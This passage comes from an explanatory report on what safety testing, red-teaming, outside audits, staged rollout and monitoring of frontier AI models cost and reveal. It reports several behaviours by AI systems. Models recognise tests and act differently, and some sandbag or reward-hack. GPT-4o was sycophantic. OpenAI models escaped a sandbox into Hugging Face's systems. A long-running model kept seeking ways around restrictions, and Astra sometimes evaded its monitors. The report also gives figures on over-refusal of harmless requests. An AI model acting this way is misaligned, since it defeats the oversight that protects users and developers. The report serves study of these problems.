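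The rule of three also shows how many tries an attacker needs. If a prompt gets a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, someone who sends it 30,000 times has a 95% chance of getting one, unless monitoring stops them first. At 10 cents a try, that costs $3,000. Attackers also choose their prompts deliberately, and they can refine them after each refusal and share the versions that work. A failure rate measured on a fixed set of prompts is therefore a poor guide to how often they will succeed, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts don't account for such attackers.

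A model may also recognize that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for this ability, explains that this can bias test results in either direction. The model may behave well because testers are watching, or badly because it can tell that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

Research from 2025 and 2026 shows that models can often tell tests from real use. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that frontier models did much better than chance when researchers asked them to sort transcripts into the two categories. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that this ability grows with model size.

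The evidence is less consistent on how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behavior. In one set of experiments, adding or removing remarks about being tested in a model's written reasoning changed how often it took covert actions. Similar edits had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. Both results may be right, since the models and tasks differed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) recounts that at least one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable. A model that never mentions being tested may still have noticed, because researchers can find a distinction between tests and real use in models' internal activity.

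Larger tests don't solve this problem. Suppose a model recognizes 90% of its tests and always behaves well in those. Then only 300,000 of 3 million clean trials provide evidence about real use, and the upper limit on the failure rate is one in 100,000 instead of one in a million. If the model recognizes every test, the trials set no limit.

*A Calibrated Instrument* describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test. When they adjusted the model's internal activity during the test, it behaved as it did with real users. The technique requires access to the model's internals, and a habit that researchers deliberately trained into a model may be easier to switch off than one it picked up on its own.

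## What red-teaming and outside evaluation cost

Trials that turn up no failures reveal little about what a determined attacker could do, so a laboratory also has to pay for a deliberate search for weaknesses. It can reuse some of this work for the next model but has to redo the rest each time.

### Which costs return with every model

A thorough evaluation of the retrained checkpoint has six parts.

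| Part | What it involves | When the laboratory pays |
|---|---|---|
| Building tasks | Writing test problems and the simulated settings they run in | Mostly once, plus replacements for tasks that leak or become too easy |
| Running the model | Compute for every attempt | For every model |
| Eliciting full capability | Finding the prompts, tools and settings that bring out the model's best work | Largely again for every model |
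| Expert attack | Searching for new ways past the safeguards | For every model, though testers keep the attacks they find |
| Grading | Deciding whether each answer was correct or harmful | Once for an automatic grader, then for compute and human review |
| Safety report | Explaining what the results mean for this release | For every model |

Building good tasks is difficult, and the rest of an evaluation depends on it. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that calling a model safer than its predecessor means only that it scored better on tests somebody built. Reusing tasks lowers the cost per model. If a set of tasks costs F to build, and v to run, grade and interpret for each model, the average cost over n models is F/n + v. With illustrative values of $1 million for F and $100,000 for v, the average is $300,000 for five models and $120,000 for 50, and it can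 never fall below $100,000.

Gray Swan, a testing company, reuses its tests on a large scale. Its public results page, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, lists 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. The company keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data. If they leaked, it would have to pay for new ones.

Elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full capabilities, is harder to reuse. Testers may rewrite prompts, supply better tools, allow more attempts or fine-tune the model. If they stop too early, the model looks less capable, and therefore safer, than it is. METR expected that more elicitation would have raised the scores in its 2025 tests of OpenAI's o3, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. Methods that worked on one model can fail on the next. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026),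 a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, mentions new reasoning settings that invalidated evaluators' assumptions without warning.

The most visible expense is paying people to attack models. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, launched a $500,000 red-teaming challenge on scheming, according to Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models*. A model is scheming when it covertly works toward goals its developers didn't intend. Someone must also run the contest and judge the entries. Gray Swan, which uses attacks from public competitions in its benchmarks, lists 19 of these competitions and 8.5 million red-teaming conversations. At the earlier example price of 10 cents per conversation, running the models for all of them would cost $850,000.

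At ten minutes each, reviewing the 300 false alarms in the earlier example would also take an expert 50 hours.

Outsiders can sometimes save money by reviewing an expensive test instead of repeating it, though they then depend on the company for their evidence. Before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models, OpenAI fine-tuned them to be as dangerous as possible, to see what a malicious user could achieve. Few outside organizations could have run that experiment, so OpenAI gave assessors its methods and results to examine over several weeks. OpenAI changed the final procedure in response to their comments and published its reasons for rejecting the recommendations it didn't adopt.

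### Measuring how much a model helps people

To assess the risk from biological weapons, testers need to know whether a model would help a novice do something the novice couldn't do alone. A human-uplift trial measures this directly. One group attempts a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task with the model's help, and a second group attempts it with ordinary resources such as a search engine.

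The number of participants depends on how small an effect the laboratory wants to detect. For the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), each group needs roughly this many people:

16·p(1 − p)/d²

Here p is the average of the two groups' success rates and d is the difference between them. If the model raises success from 10% to 40%, a trial needs about 33 people in each group. If it raises success only from 10% to 20%, the trial needs about 200 in each. If each participant works for 16 hours at $50 an hour, the first trial costs about $53,000 in wages and the second about $320,000, before supervision and laboratory space. Showing that a model helps a great deal therefore costs much less than supporting a certificate that it hardly helps at all.

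The results from the group without the model don't depend on which checkpoint the laboratory is testing, so a later trial could reuse them if the tasks, the participants and the ordinary resources hadn't changed much. That would halve the later trial's wage bill.

OpenAI used a cheaper substitute for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It invited biology experts to try their own scenarios on a "helpful-only" model, which answers even harmful requests. The experts then scored how much the model's guidance would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice. Experts can tell a usable laboratory step from a vague summary, which many automatic graders can't do reliably. But their scores for novices are estimates, and people who have a skill may misjudge what beginners find hard.

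### What automation saves and misses

A regression suite is a fixed set of tests that engineers rerun after every change to see whether an old problem has returned. It suits frequent updates because the tests already exist and a computer can grade most of the answers.

Statisticians can make these suites much smaller. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, published by the UK AI Security Institute, borrowed a method from school examinations. In a common version of it, the probability that a model passes a test item is:

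1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's level on some trait, such as truthfulness, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. An item is most informative when b is close to θ, because the model then has an even chance of passing. After each answer, the tester updates the estimate of θ and picks an item with a difficulty close to it. Using data on 192 models and eight safety benchmarks, the researchers found that about ten well-chosen items could replace several of the benchmarks and cut the cost by 97% to 99%.

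That saving applies to running the tests, which may be a small part of the bill. Suppose $30,000 of the $100,000 repeat cost in the example above is compute for 3,000 agent tasks. Even if the method worked as well on agent tasks, a 98% saving on compute would reduce the total only to about $71,000. The short test also uses patterns from earlier models to predict the answers to items it leaves out, and a retrained checkpoint that fails in a new way may not fit those patterns. The same method can detect crude sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, but it might miss subtler sandbagging.

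Automated attackers go further by looking for failures that nobody has recorded. Anthropic says its internal system for finding jailbreaks matched hundreds of bug-bounty participants. That system had the clear target of finding dangerous answers that got past a classifier. A computer can try thousands of variations when another program can recognize success, but automation is harder when success depends on whether a biological procedure would work in a real laboratory.

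Testers can also miss attacks because of the target they choose. An attacker can split a harmful project into innocent-looking requests and send them from several accounts. Brundage and colleagues point out that researchers demonstrated this method and people later used it in practice, while most outside tests of safeguards still cover one system at a time. An automated attacker confined to single conversations would never find this method.

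Different teams miss different problems, which is one reason to pay for more than one. After Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, Anthropic concluded that no single team could explore every useful evaluation idea, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*.

Regression suites remain useful for comparing systems. In November 2026, Gray Swan estimated that a single attempt had a 1.4% chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra's chemical-weapons safeguards and a 5.7% chance of breaking Gemini 4 Neon's. This is good evidence that Astra better resists the attacks in that suite, but weaker evidence that it would better resist new ones.

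### What an outside audit costs

Brundage and colleagues give rough cost estimates for four levels of audit, "with very high uncertainty". Audits at every level cover some of the company's practices as well as its models, and the higher levels rely less on what the company says.

| Level | Typical length | Estimated price | How far auditors trust the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | They accept most of its statements |
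| 2, moderate | Several months or more | About $1 million or more | They check samples of its records and repeat some of its tests |
| 3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | They can examine any system or decision |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | They look for deliberate deception |

Only the first level had been tried when the paper appeared in January 2026. The authors thought the second would be feasible later that year and the others in 2027 at the earliest, so the higher prices are forecasts.

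A recent project offers a check on the second price. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would work inside OpenAI for four months, or two person-years in total. If a specialist costs $400,000 a year, including overheads, the labor costs $800,000. Compute and management could plausibly bring the total to about $1 million.

For a laboratory that releases often, continuous oversight is a better buy than repeated first-level audits. A first-level audit every month would cost between $3.6 million and $7.2 million a year, about as much as the estimate for continuous oversight, and the auditors would have to learn how the laboratory's systems work each time.

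### How long testers get

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given testers six months for GPT-4 but only days for newer models, including o3. One of GPT-4's testers said that some dangerous capabilities became apparent only two months into testing, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*. Another person who knew about the o3 tests said, "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important."

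OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said it had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. A former employee also criticized OpenAI for testing early checkpoints instead of the versions it released, but the company said the two were nearly identical. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said that outside assessors of o3 had received the final launch candidates as well as early checkpoints.

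The reply is reasonable for tests that a computer can run and grade, which might take a day instead of a month. It is less convincing for discoveries like the one in GPT-4. If testers need 60 days on average to find such a capability, then by the formula for checking a single change, they have a 95% chance of finding it in six months but only a 15% chance in ten days. Automation would have to make the search six times as fast for ten days of testing to match 60. One late discovery is a poor basis for estimating the average, and nobody has published how hard the GPT-4 testers were looking during those two months. The Decoder also noted that OpenAI had promised to fine-tune models to measure their potential for misuse but had reportedly done so only with older, less capable ones, an omission that faster testing doesn't explain.

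In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues found that outside evaluators still seldom had more than a few weeks to do their work, and often had only days. They thought limits on time and resources might be the biggest obstacle to rigorous work.

Technical problems can use up much of a short testing window. Evaluators described bugs that appeared only after hours of testing, tight limits on how fast they could query a model, and updates that invalidated earlier results. Suppose an evaluator has 3,000 agent tasks that last an hour each and may run 20 at a time. The tasks take 150 hours, or just over six days. If the developer updates the model on the fifth day and the tasks have to be rerun, a two-week window leaves little time to investigate surprising results.

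By late 2026, some evaluators had more time. Apollo's four months at OpenAI and a six-week pilot by Transluce, another nonprofit, cover training and internal testing instead of the last days before a launch. This work can continue while models are released and replaced, so a longer assessment needn't delay a release.

### Money, people, access and time

Money is the least scarce of these inputs. If the retrained checkpoint earns $5 million a day, as in the earlier example, it earns enough in about three hours to cover the most expensive first-level audit. Testing also costs little compared with training. An old estimate by a blogger, which the Astral Codex Ten scene wiki's *Apollo Research* reproduces, put an internal testing team at $25 million a year and training GPT-6 at $25 billion or more. A year of testing would then cost at most 0.1% as much as the training. Both figures were guesses,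 but they would have to be wrong by a very large factor to make testing look expensive.

If the release has to wait three weeks for the audit, the laboratory loses $105 million in revenue, at least 175 times the auditor's fee. A manager who complains about the cost of outside testing is therefore probably complaining about the wait. Evaluators can avoid much of this delay by starting on earlier checkpoints, but they then need access to models that the laboratory still regards as secret.

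Skilled people are also scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time for outside organizations evaluating the safety of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo had 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Unless Apollo has grown since, its six people at OpenAI are at least 30% of its staff.

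The field could complete many such projects only under generous assumptions. If 300 specialists worked in teams of six and did nothing else, they could complete 150 four-month assessments a year, which would give each of ten laboratories 15, or little more than one a month. Higher pay would attract more people over time, and Brundage and colleagues think the field could already cover most developers at the lower levels by drawing on related professions. But it couldn't suddenly provide the highest level for everyone.

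Access is the one input an evaluator can't buy. Companies decide what outsiders may see, and in January 2026 evaluators hardly ever saw training data or a model's internals. A larger budget would only have let them run more tests on the same restricted version. Calendar time is probably the tightest limit for routine updates, but access is the tightest for a serious investigation of a company's most capable models, because a larger team or more time wouldn't let evaluators examine what the company withholds.

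### The case for evaluators inside the company

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have prevented OpenAI's security incident involving Hugging Face, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could do harm while the company was still using it internally. Much of the danger also depends on procedures, such as whether monitors cover every internal use, and an outsider who can only query the model can't inspect those. Apollo proposes embedded evaluation, in which outside specialists work within the company with access similar to an employee's.

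In September 2026, after the incident became public, Anthropic promised such access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then did the same. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported that a team from METR had begun to receive this access and would publish its findings.

OpenAI's version is narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not "employee-like". Its staff can read selected internal evaluations and the models' raw reasoning, and can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant those requests. METR's first assessment covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, METR can choose its own priorities within that run and will look for misbehavior that the company's tests and monitors missed.

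Apollo's team will examine four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests can't provoke subversion, that no model has attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Claims like these would suit a certificate because evidence could disprove each one.

Critics doubt that the evaluators will see enough. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee not on an approved list. OpenAI responded that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees,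 and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

By December 4, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Nightingale's researchers warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite conclusion. If so, two person-years of scarce labor would produce much less evidence than it could have with fuller access.

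### Whether the evaluators are independent

In *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, AI Evaluator Forum asks that evaluators keep full editorial control, do no other significant business with the company, and accept no payment that depends on their findings. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors and says payment never depends on the results. Transluce accepts no fee for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the compute.

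Even a fixed fee can influence an evaluator who hopes for another contract. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for consulting work there before Enron collapsed. An AI evaluator that refuses payment still needs the developer's goodwill to get access to its next model.

The right to publish matters as much as the fee. OpenAI's 2025 contracts required assessors to get its written approval before publishing work based on unreleased models. Apollo says that under the new pilot, OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but can't ask for cuts simply because a finding is unfavorable, and that Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. Transluce has similar rights but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. *OpenAI sets out what safety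 assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This delay is sensible for a jailbreak that others could copy, but less so for evidence that a release decision was wrong.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, that it has too few people, and that Anthropic could revoke its authority at any time. The last objection is the strongest, since a bank can't dismiss its government supervisors.

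So far there is less evidence for the suspicion that friendship makes METR lenient. In November 2026, it published a report on how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own model development, which NPR says alarmed people who worry about AI systems building their successors. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that other critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people fear an AI catastrophe. Such ties could lead an evaluator to exaggerate a danger, whereas friendship or money could lead it to play one down.

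Different funding would remove one source of bias, though laboratories would still control auditors' access. Brundage and colleagues discuss payment by insurers, who lose money if they misjudge a risk, and a levy on the whole industry. A levy of 0.1% on a laboratory with revenue of $5 million a day would raise about $1.8 million a year, enough for one second-level audit and perhaps two first-level ones.

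## What staged rollout costs and what it reveals

Before each stage of a rollout, the laboratory should decide what would make it turn back.

| Stage | Who bears the risk | What the laboratory measures | What should trigger a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Employees, the company's own systems, and outsiders if the model escapes its test environment | Logged actions, monitor alerts, staff complaints | An attempt to get around a restriction |
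| Trusted partners | Vetted organizations and their customers | Usefulness, bugs, refusals of legitimate work | Misuse by a partner, or an ability that the safeguards don't cover |
| Small share of traffic | Perhaps 1% of users | Ratings and failure rates, compared with the old version | A failure rate above a limit set in advance |
| General access | Everyone, including the possible victims of attackers | User reports, monitor alerts, new jailbreaks | A confirmed serious failure or a wave of complaints |

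To roll back a release, the laboratory sends traffic to the old version, so it has to keep that version ready to run. Rolling back is harder when several parts have changed. Suppose the laboratory with two changes waiting releases both the new checkpoint and the new classifier. If it then withdraws only the checkpoint, users get the old checkpoint behind the new classifier, a combination that may have no certificate. If it withdraws the classifier, the jailbreak will work again.

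### How many failures come before the first report

Suppose people use the assistant 10 million times a day and it fails once in a million uses, or 10 times a day. If users report 5% of the failures, the laboratory waits about two days on average for the first report, and about 20 failures have occurred by then.

If a model is used N times a day, fails at a rate of p, and users report a share r of the failures, the first report comes after an average of 1/(Npr) days and 1/r failures. Releasing to a smaller group lowers N, which lengthens the wait but doesn't change the average number of failures before the first report. It does reduce the number of failures that occur afterward, while staff confirm the problem and withdraw the model. The table assumes that this takes two days.

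| Failure rate | Share of traffic | Wait for first report | Failures by then | Failures in the next two days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 5 hours | 20 | 200 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 3 minutes | 20 | 20,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 200 days | 20 | 0.2 |
| 1 in a million | 100% | 2 days | 20 | 20 |

Starting with 1% of users prevents almost 20,000 occurrences of the frequent failure but about 20 of the rare one, and those 20 only if the laboratory stays at 1% for more than six months. In a two-week stage at 1%, the rare failure would probably happen once or twice, and there is only a 7% chance that anyone would report it. Staff may also want more than one report before they act, and if they wait for five, about 100 failures occur first.

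Twenty failures do little damage if each is an answer in the wrong language, because the user notices at once and can ask the assistant to redo it. Hidden failures are worse because r, the share of failures that users report, is small. If the assistant writes code with a subtle security hole, perhaps one user in 1,000 notices, and about 1,000 failures occur over 100 days before the first report. If the hole also does no visible damage for a month, the assistant will write another 300 programs with it before anyone could know about the first.

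For a catastrophic harm, one failure is already too many. If the assistant gives usable help with a weapon, the person most likely to notice is the one who asked for it, and they won't report it. Automated monitoring helps by raising r. A monitor that catches half of the failures would give its first alert after about two failures, or about five hours.

All of this assumes that the laboratory can withdraw the model. It can't withdraw published weights, so the 10 failures a day would continue no matter how early the first report came. A laboratory that intends to publish the weights can run the earlier stages on its own servers, but publication exposes everyone at once.

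### Replaying old conversations

A laboratory can get some of this evidence before any user has the new model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested one method on OpenAI's GPT-5 series. They took random conversations with the previous model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior. Because the prompts came from real users, the new model suspected a test about as rarely as it did in ordinary use.

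The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. When a kind of misbehavior became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the method predicted the direction 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, though, it did no better overall than assuming every rate would stay the same, partly because many rates hardly changed.

The method's worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", a way for a model to earn reward in training without doing what its developers intended. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. At 10 million replies a day, that would mean 3,520 cases instead of the predicted 170. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the replay and the live system, which better engineering could reduce.

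They also estimated that the lowest rate at which they could expect to detect a new misbehavior was about 0.003%, the same limit that the rule of three gives for 100,000 clean conversations. A failure just under that rate would still occur almost 300 times a day. Because every replayed conversation began with an older model, the method can't show what people will try once they learn what the new one can do.

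### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The usefulness of a small first stage depends on what the laboratory measures during it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that combined several changes, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but the combined model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

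Before the launch, OpenAI's fixed tests generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, which gives a small group the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. The group liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the test results more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the model.

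OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made it clear that the model was sycophantic. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which quickly removed much of the sycophancy, and on Monday it started restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, and 500 million people used the service each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

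The A/B test measured approval, and people tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so the fault probably improved the score. A longer test with the same measurements might only have strengthened the case for launching. In other respects this was an easy case for staged rollout, because the fault was common, users could see it, and the developer could replace the model. OpenAI later said that launching had been the wrong decision and promised to let behavioral problems block a launch even when the metrics look good. Some of the harm may have outlasted the update, since restoring the old version doesn't undo decisions people made on the new one's advice.

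### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic stopped the rollout of Claude Mythos Preview at the partner stage. Staff began using an early version on February 24, 2026, after a 24-hour review. According to Anthropic's system card, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own in testing. In early April the company therefore gave access to only about 50 organizations, for defensive work. Its Responsible Scaling Policy didn't require this restriction.

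Anthropic's partners in the restricted stage included Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Its *Project Glasswing* promised up to $100 million in usage credits, enough for 800 billion output tokens at the listed price of $125 per million. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced that about 150 more organizations would join. The restricted stage thus tested the model and gave defenders a head start, though Anthropic said the bottleneck was now checking, disclosing and patching the flaws.

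The stage gave these abilities to only about 200 organizations, though Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organizations and researchers to need them. Because the partners were all vetted defenders, Anthropic also had to rely on models already available to the public for its bug bounty and its intelligence on attackers.

Anthropic (2026) released its next model in two configurations, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. It released Fable to the public with stronger safeguards. On June 12 the US government ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, and Anthropic disabled both configurations for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it understood the reason to be a jailbreak, and that the demonstration it had reviewed exposed only minor, known flaws. Fortune (2026) reported that access returned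 about two weeks later.

Anthropic argued that if every developer had to recall a model over one narrow jailbreak, new releases would essentially halt. The company has an interest in a high bar for recalls, but if no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, a rule requiring a recall for any jailbreak would apply to every model. A usable rule has to specify how much harm a jailbreak must make possible before it triggers a recall.

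### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI initially limited both who could use Astra and what they could use it for. On September 3, 2026, it released the model to a limited set of organizations in Daybreak, its trusted-access program for cybersecurity. Paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that this order gave businesses time to fix vulnerabilities. OpenAI had already announced that only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work at first. Other vetted defenders would be able to do so later, through an access level called Daybreak Blue.

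The model's completion rates differ greatly between access levels. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model with ordinary access completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates that an attacker could use a flaw. With Daybreak Blue, it completed 92%. Even at that level, it fully completed only 3.5% of a test set of arbitrary cyber requests.

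This arrangement let OpenAI offer most of the model widely while keeping its riskiest abilities at the partner stage. By September 29 the company had built a line of always-on agents, called dots, on top of Astra. Someone could still cross the boundary between the levels with a jailbreak or by taking over a vetted user's account. OpenAI includes both in its threat model, and individuals must turn on extra account security before using Daybreak Blue.

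### What monitoring costs

A laboratory pays for monitoring as long as people use the model. In August 2026, OpenAI reported a monitoring overhead of roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, which covers several layers of checks. Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger models, which examine the monitored model's reasoning and actions. Reserving the expensive models for suspicious cases should keep the average cost down.

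OpenAI based its 20% estimate of monitoring's compute overhead on training, evaluation and other internal work. It didn't disclose how much of its total compute it monitors, and a spokesperson said customers wouldn't be charged for the overhead, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. When OpenAI released Astra, it extended similar monitoring to all outside use that involves tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions a "significant compute cost" for this but gives no percentage.

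If the share were also 20%, and each of the 10 million daily uses cost 10 cents, monitoring would cost $200,000 a day, or $73 million a year. Running 3 million trials without a failure, enough to support a limit of one failure in a million, would cost $300,000 once. Monitoring would cost more than that within two days, though it also covers requests that no test set contains.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its system detects something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. That is much faster than the three days OpenAI needed to recognize the problem with GPT-4o, but an AI agent can do a lot in the hour these two steps can take.

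The monitor for outside users can automatically pause or end a conversation, but it runs alongside the model, so a harmful action can happen before it intervenes. Some developer requests have nothing linking them into one conversation, and the monitor can't pause those. In tests where OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, Astra sometimes succeeded, and its written reasoning was less likely than its predecessor's to reveal the evasion.

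### What false alarms cost

Monitors also interrupt people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of real failures and wrongly stops one legitimate use in 10,000. With 10 million uses and 10 failures a day, it stops eight failures and 1,000 legitimate uses, so more than 99% of its interventions are mistakes. If staff review each intervention for 10 minutes, they need 168 hours a day, or 21 people on eight-hour shifts.

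The cost to users depends on what they were doing. If each mistake wastes 15 minutes of a user's time, valued at $50 an hour, users lose $12,500 a day. If each mistake destroys an agent task that cost $10 to run and takes the user two hours to set up again, they lose $110,000 a day, which is more than half the cost of the monitoring.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might stop legitimate work, including long agent tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Users of ChatGPT or Codex may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but a task run through the developer programming interface stops.

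OpenAI hasn't published a false-alarm rate for ordinary traffic, but its system card reports results from SecureBio, an outside tester, on a set of biology requests. Astra with its biological safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. Astra let through about half as many dangerous requests but turned away nearly five times as many harmless ones. Most users would see far fewer refusals, since the test requests were all about biology.

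In cybersecurity, much of this burden falls on defenders, because finding a flaw to fix it looks a lot like finding one to exploit it. Anthropic acknowledged many users' complaints that Fable's safeguards were too broad. It also began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, a change it said "carries real costs for us with customers".

### Why internal use is risky

Internal use carries risks even though the public has no access to the model. Employees may connect it to the company's own code and computers, and testers sometimes switch off the usual safeguards. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped their isolated environment and got into Hugging Face's systems, according to The Next Web. Hugging Face was harmed before the models had been released to any customer. OpenAI believes its production safeguards would have prevented the breach,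 but Axios reported that they were off as part of the testing procedure.

Internal use can also expose failures while few people are at risk. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a limited trial of a model that works alone for long periods. The model often kept looking for ways around restrictions at which earlier models had given up. OpenAI hadn't predicted this behavior from its tests. It paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also improved the model's training and added a monitor that follows a whole task, because a series of steps can be harmful even if each step looks acceptable.

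Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. The first version of the monitor was deliberately cautious, and staff later adjusted it to interrupt legitimate work less often.

OpenAI required Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before employees could use it. The company restricted access at first and monitored all use that involved tools. Such precautions matter partly because a company has too few employees to expose rare failures quickly. If they use a model 100,000 times a day, a failure that occurs once in a million uses appears about every 10 days, and a one-week trial has an even chance of missing it.

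## What delay costs a laboratory

In the worked example of the retrained checkpoint, each day of checking cost $6 million, of which $5 million came from delay. A real delay causes several kinds of loss, which fall on different people. The table shows the losses from a six-week delay, assuming that the new model would bring in an extra $5 million a day and that 100,000 chips would sit idle.

| Loss | Who bears it | Size over six weeks | What reduces it |
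|---|---|---|---|
| Idle hardware | The laboratory | Up to $101 million | Other work for the chips |
| Revenue | The laboratory | $210 million | Making up the time later in development |
| Position against rivals | The laboratory and its investors | Unknown | Rivals that delay too |
| Benefits withheld | Users and the people they serve | Unknown | Another company's model that does the same job |

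### Idle and redirected hardware

A pause wastes part of the short working life of chips the laboratory has already bought. If a chip costs $35,000 and the company writes it off over four years, it loses about $24 of value a day, and 100,000 chips lose $2.4 million. The price and the write-off period are both assumptions. Writing the chips off over three years gives $3.2 million a day, and over six years $1.6 million. Including networking and buildings might double any of these figures. Even then, idling 100,000 chips for two weeks would waste tens of millions of dollars.

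Few chips would stand idle. During OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026, product work and most research continued, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*. Spare chips can also serve customers. That September, OpenAI was so short of computing capacity that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. If 80% of the chips take on other work worth three-quarters as much as the planned work, the laboratory recovers 60% of the loss, and the cost falls from $2.4 million a day to $960,000, or about $40 million over six weeks.

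A laboratory can't switch its chips to other work if that work is on hold too. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then decided workload by workload what could resume. It gave safety and alignment research priority in the move to more secure environments, and a significant number of workloads were still on hold in mid-August.

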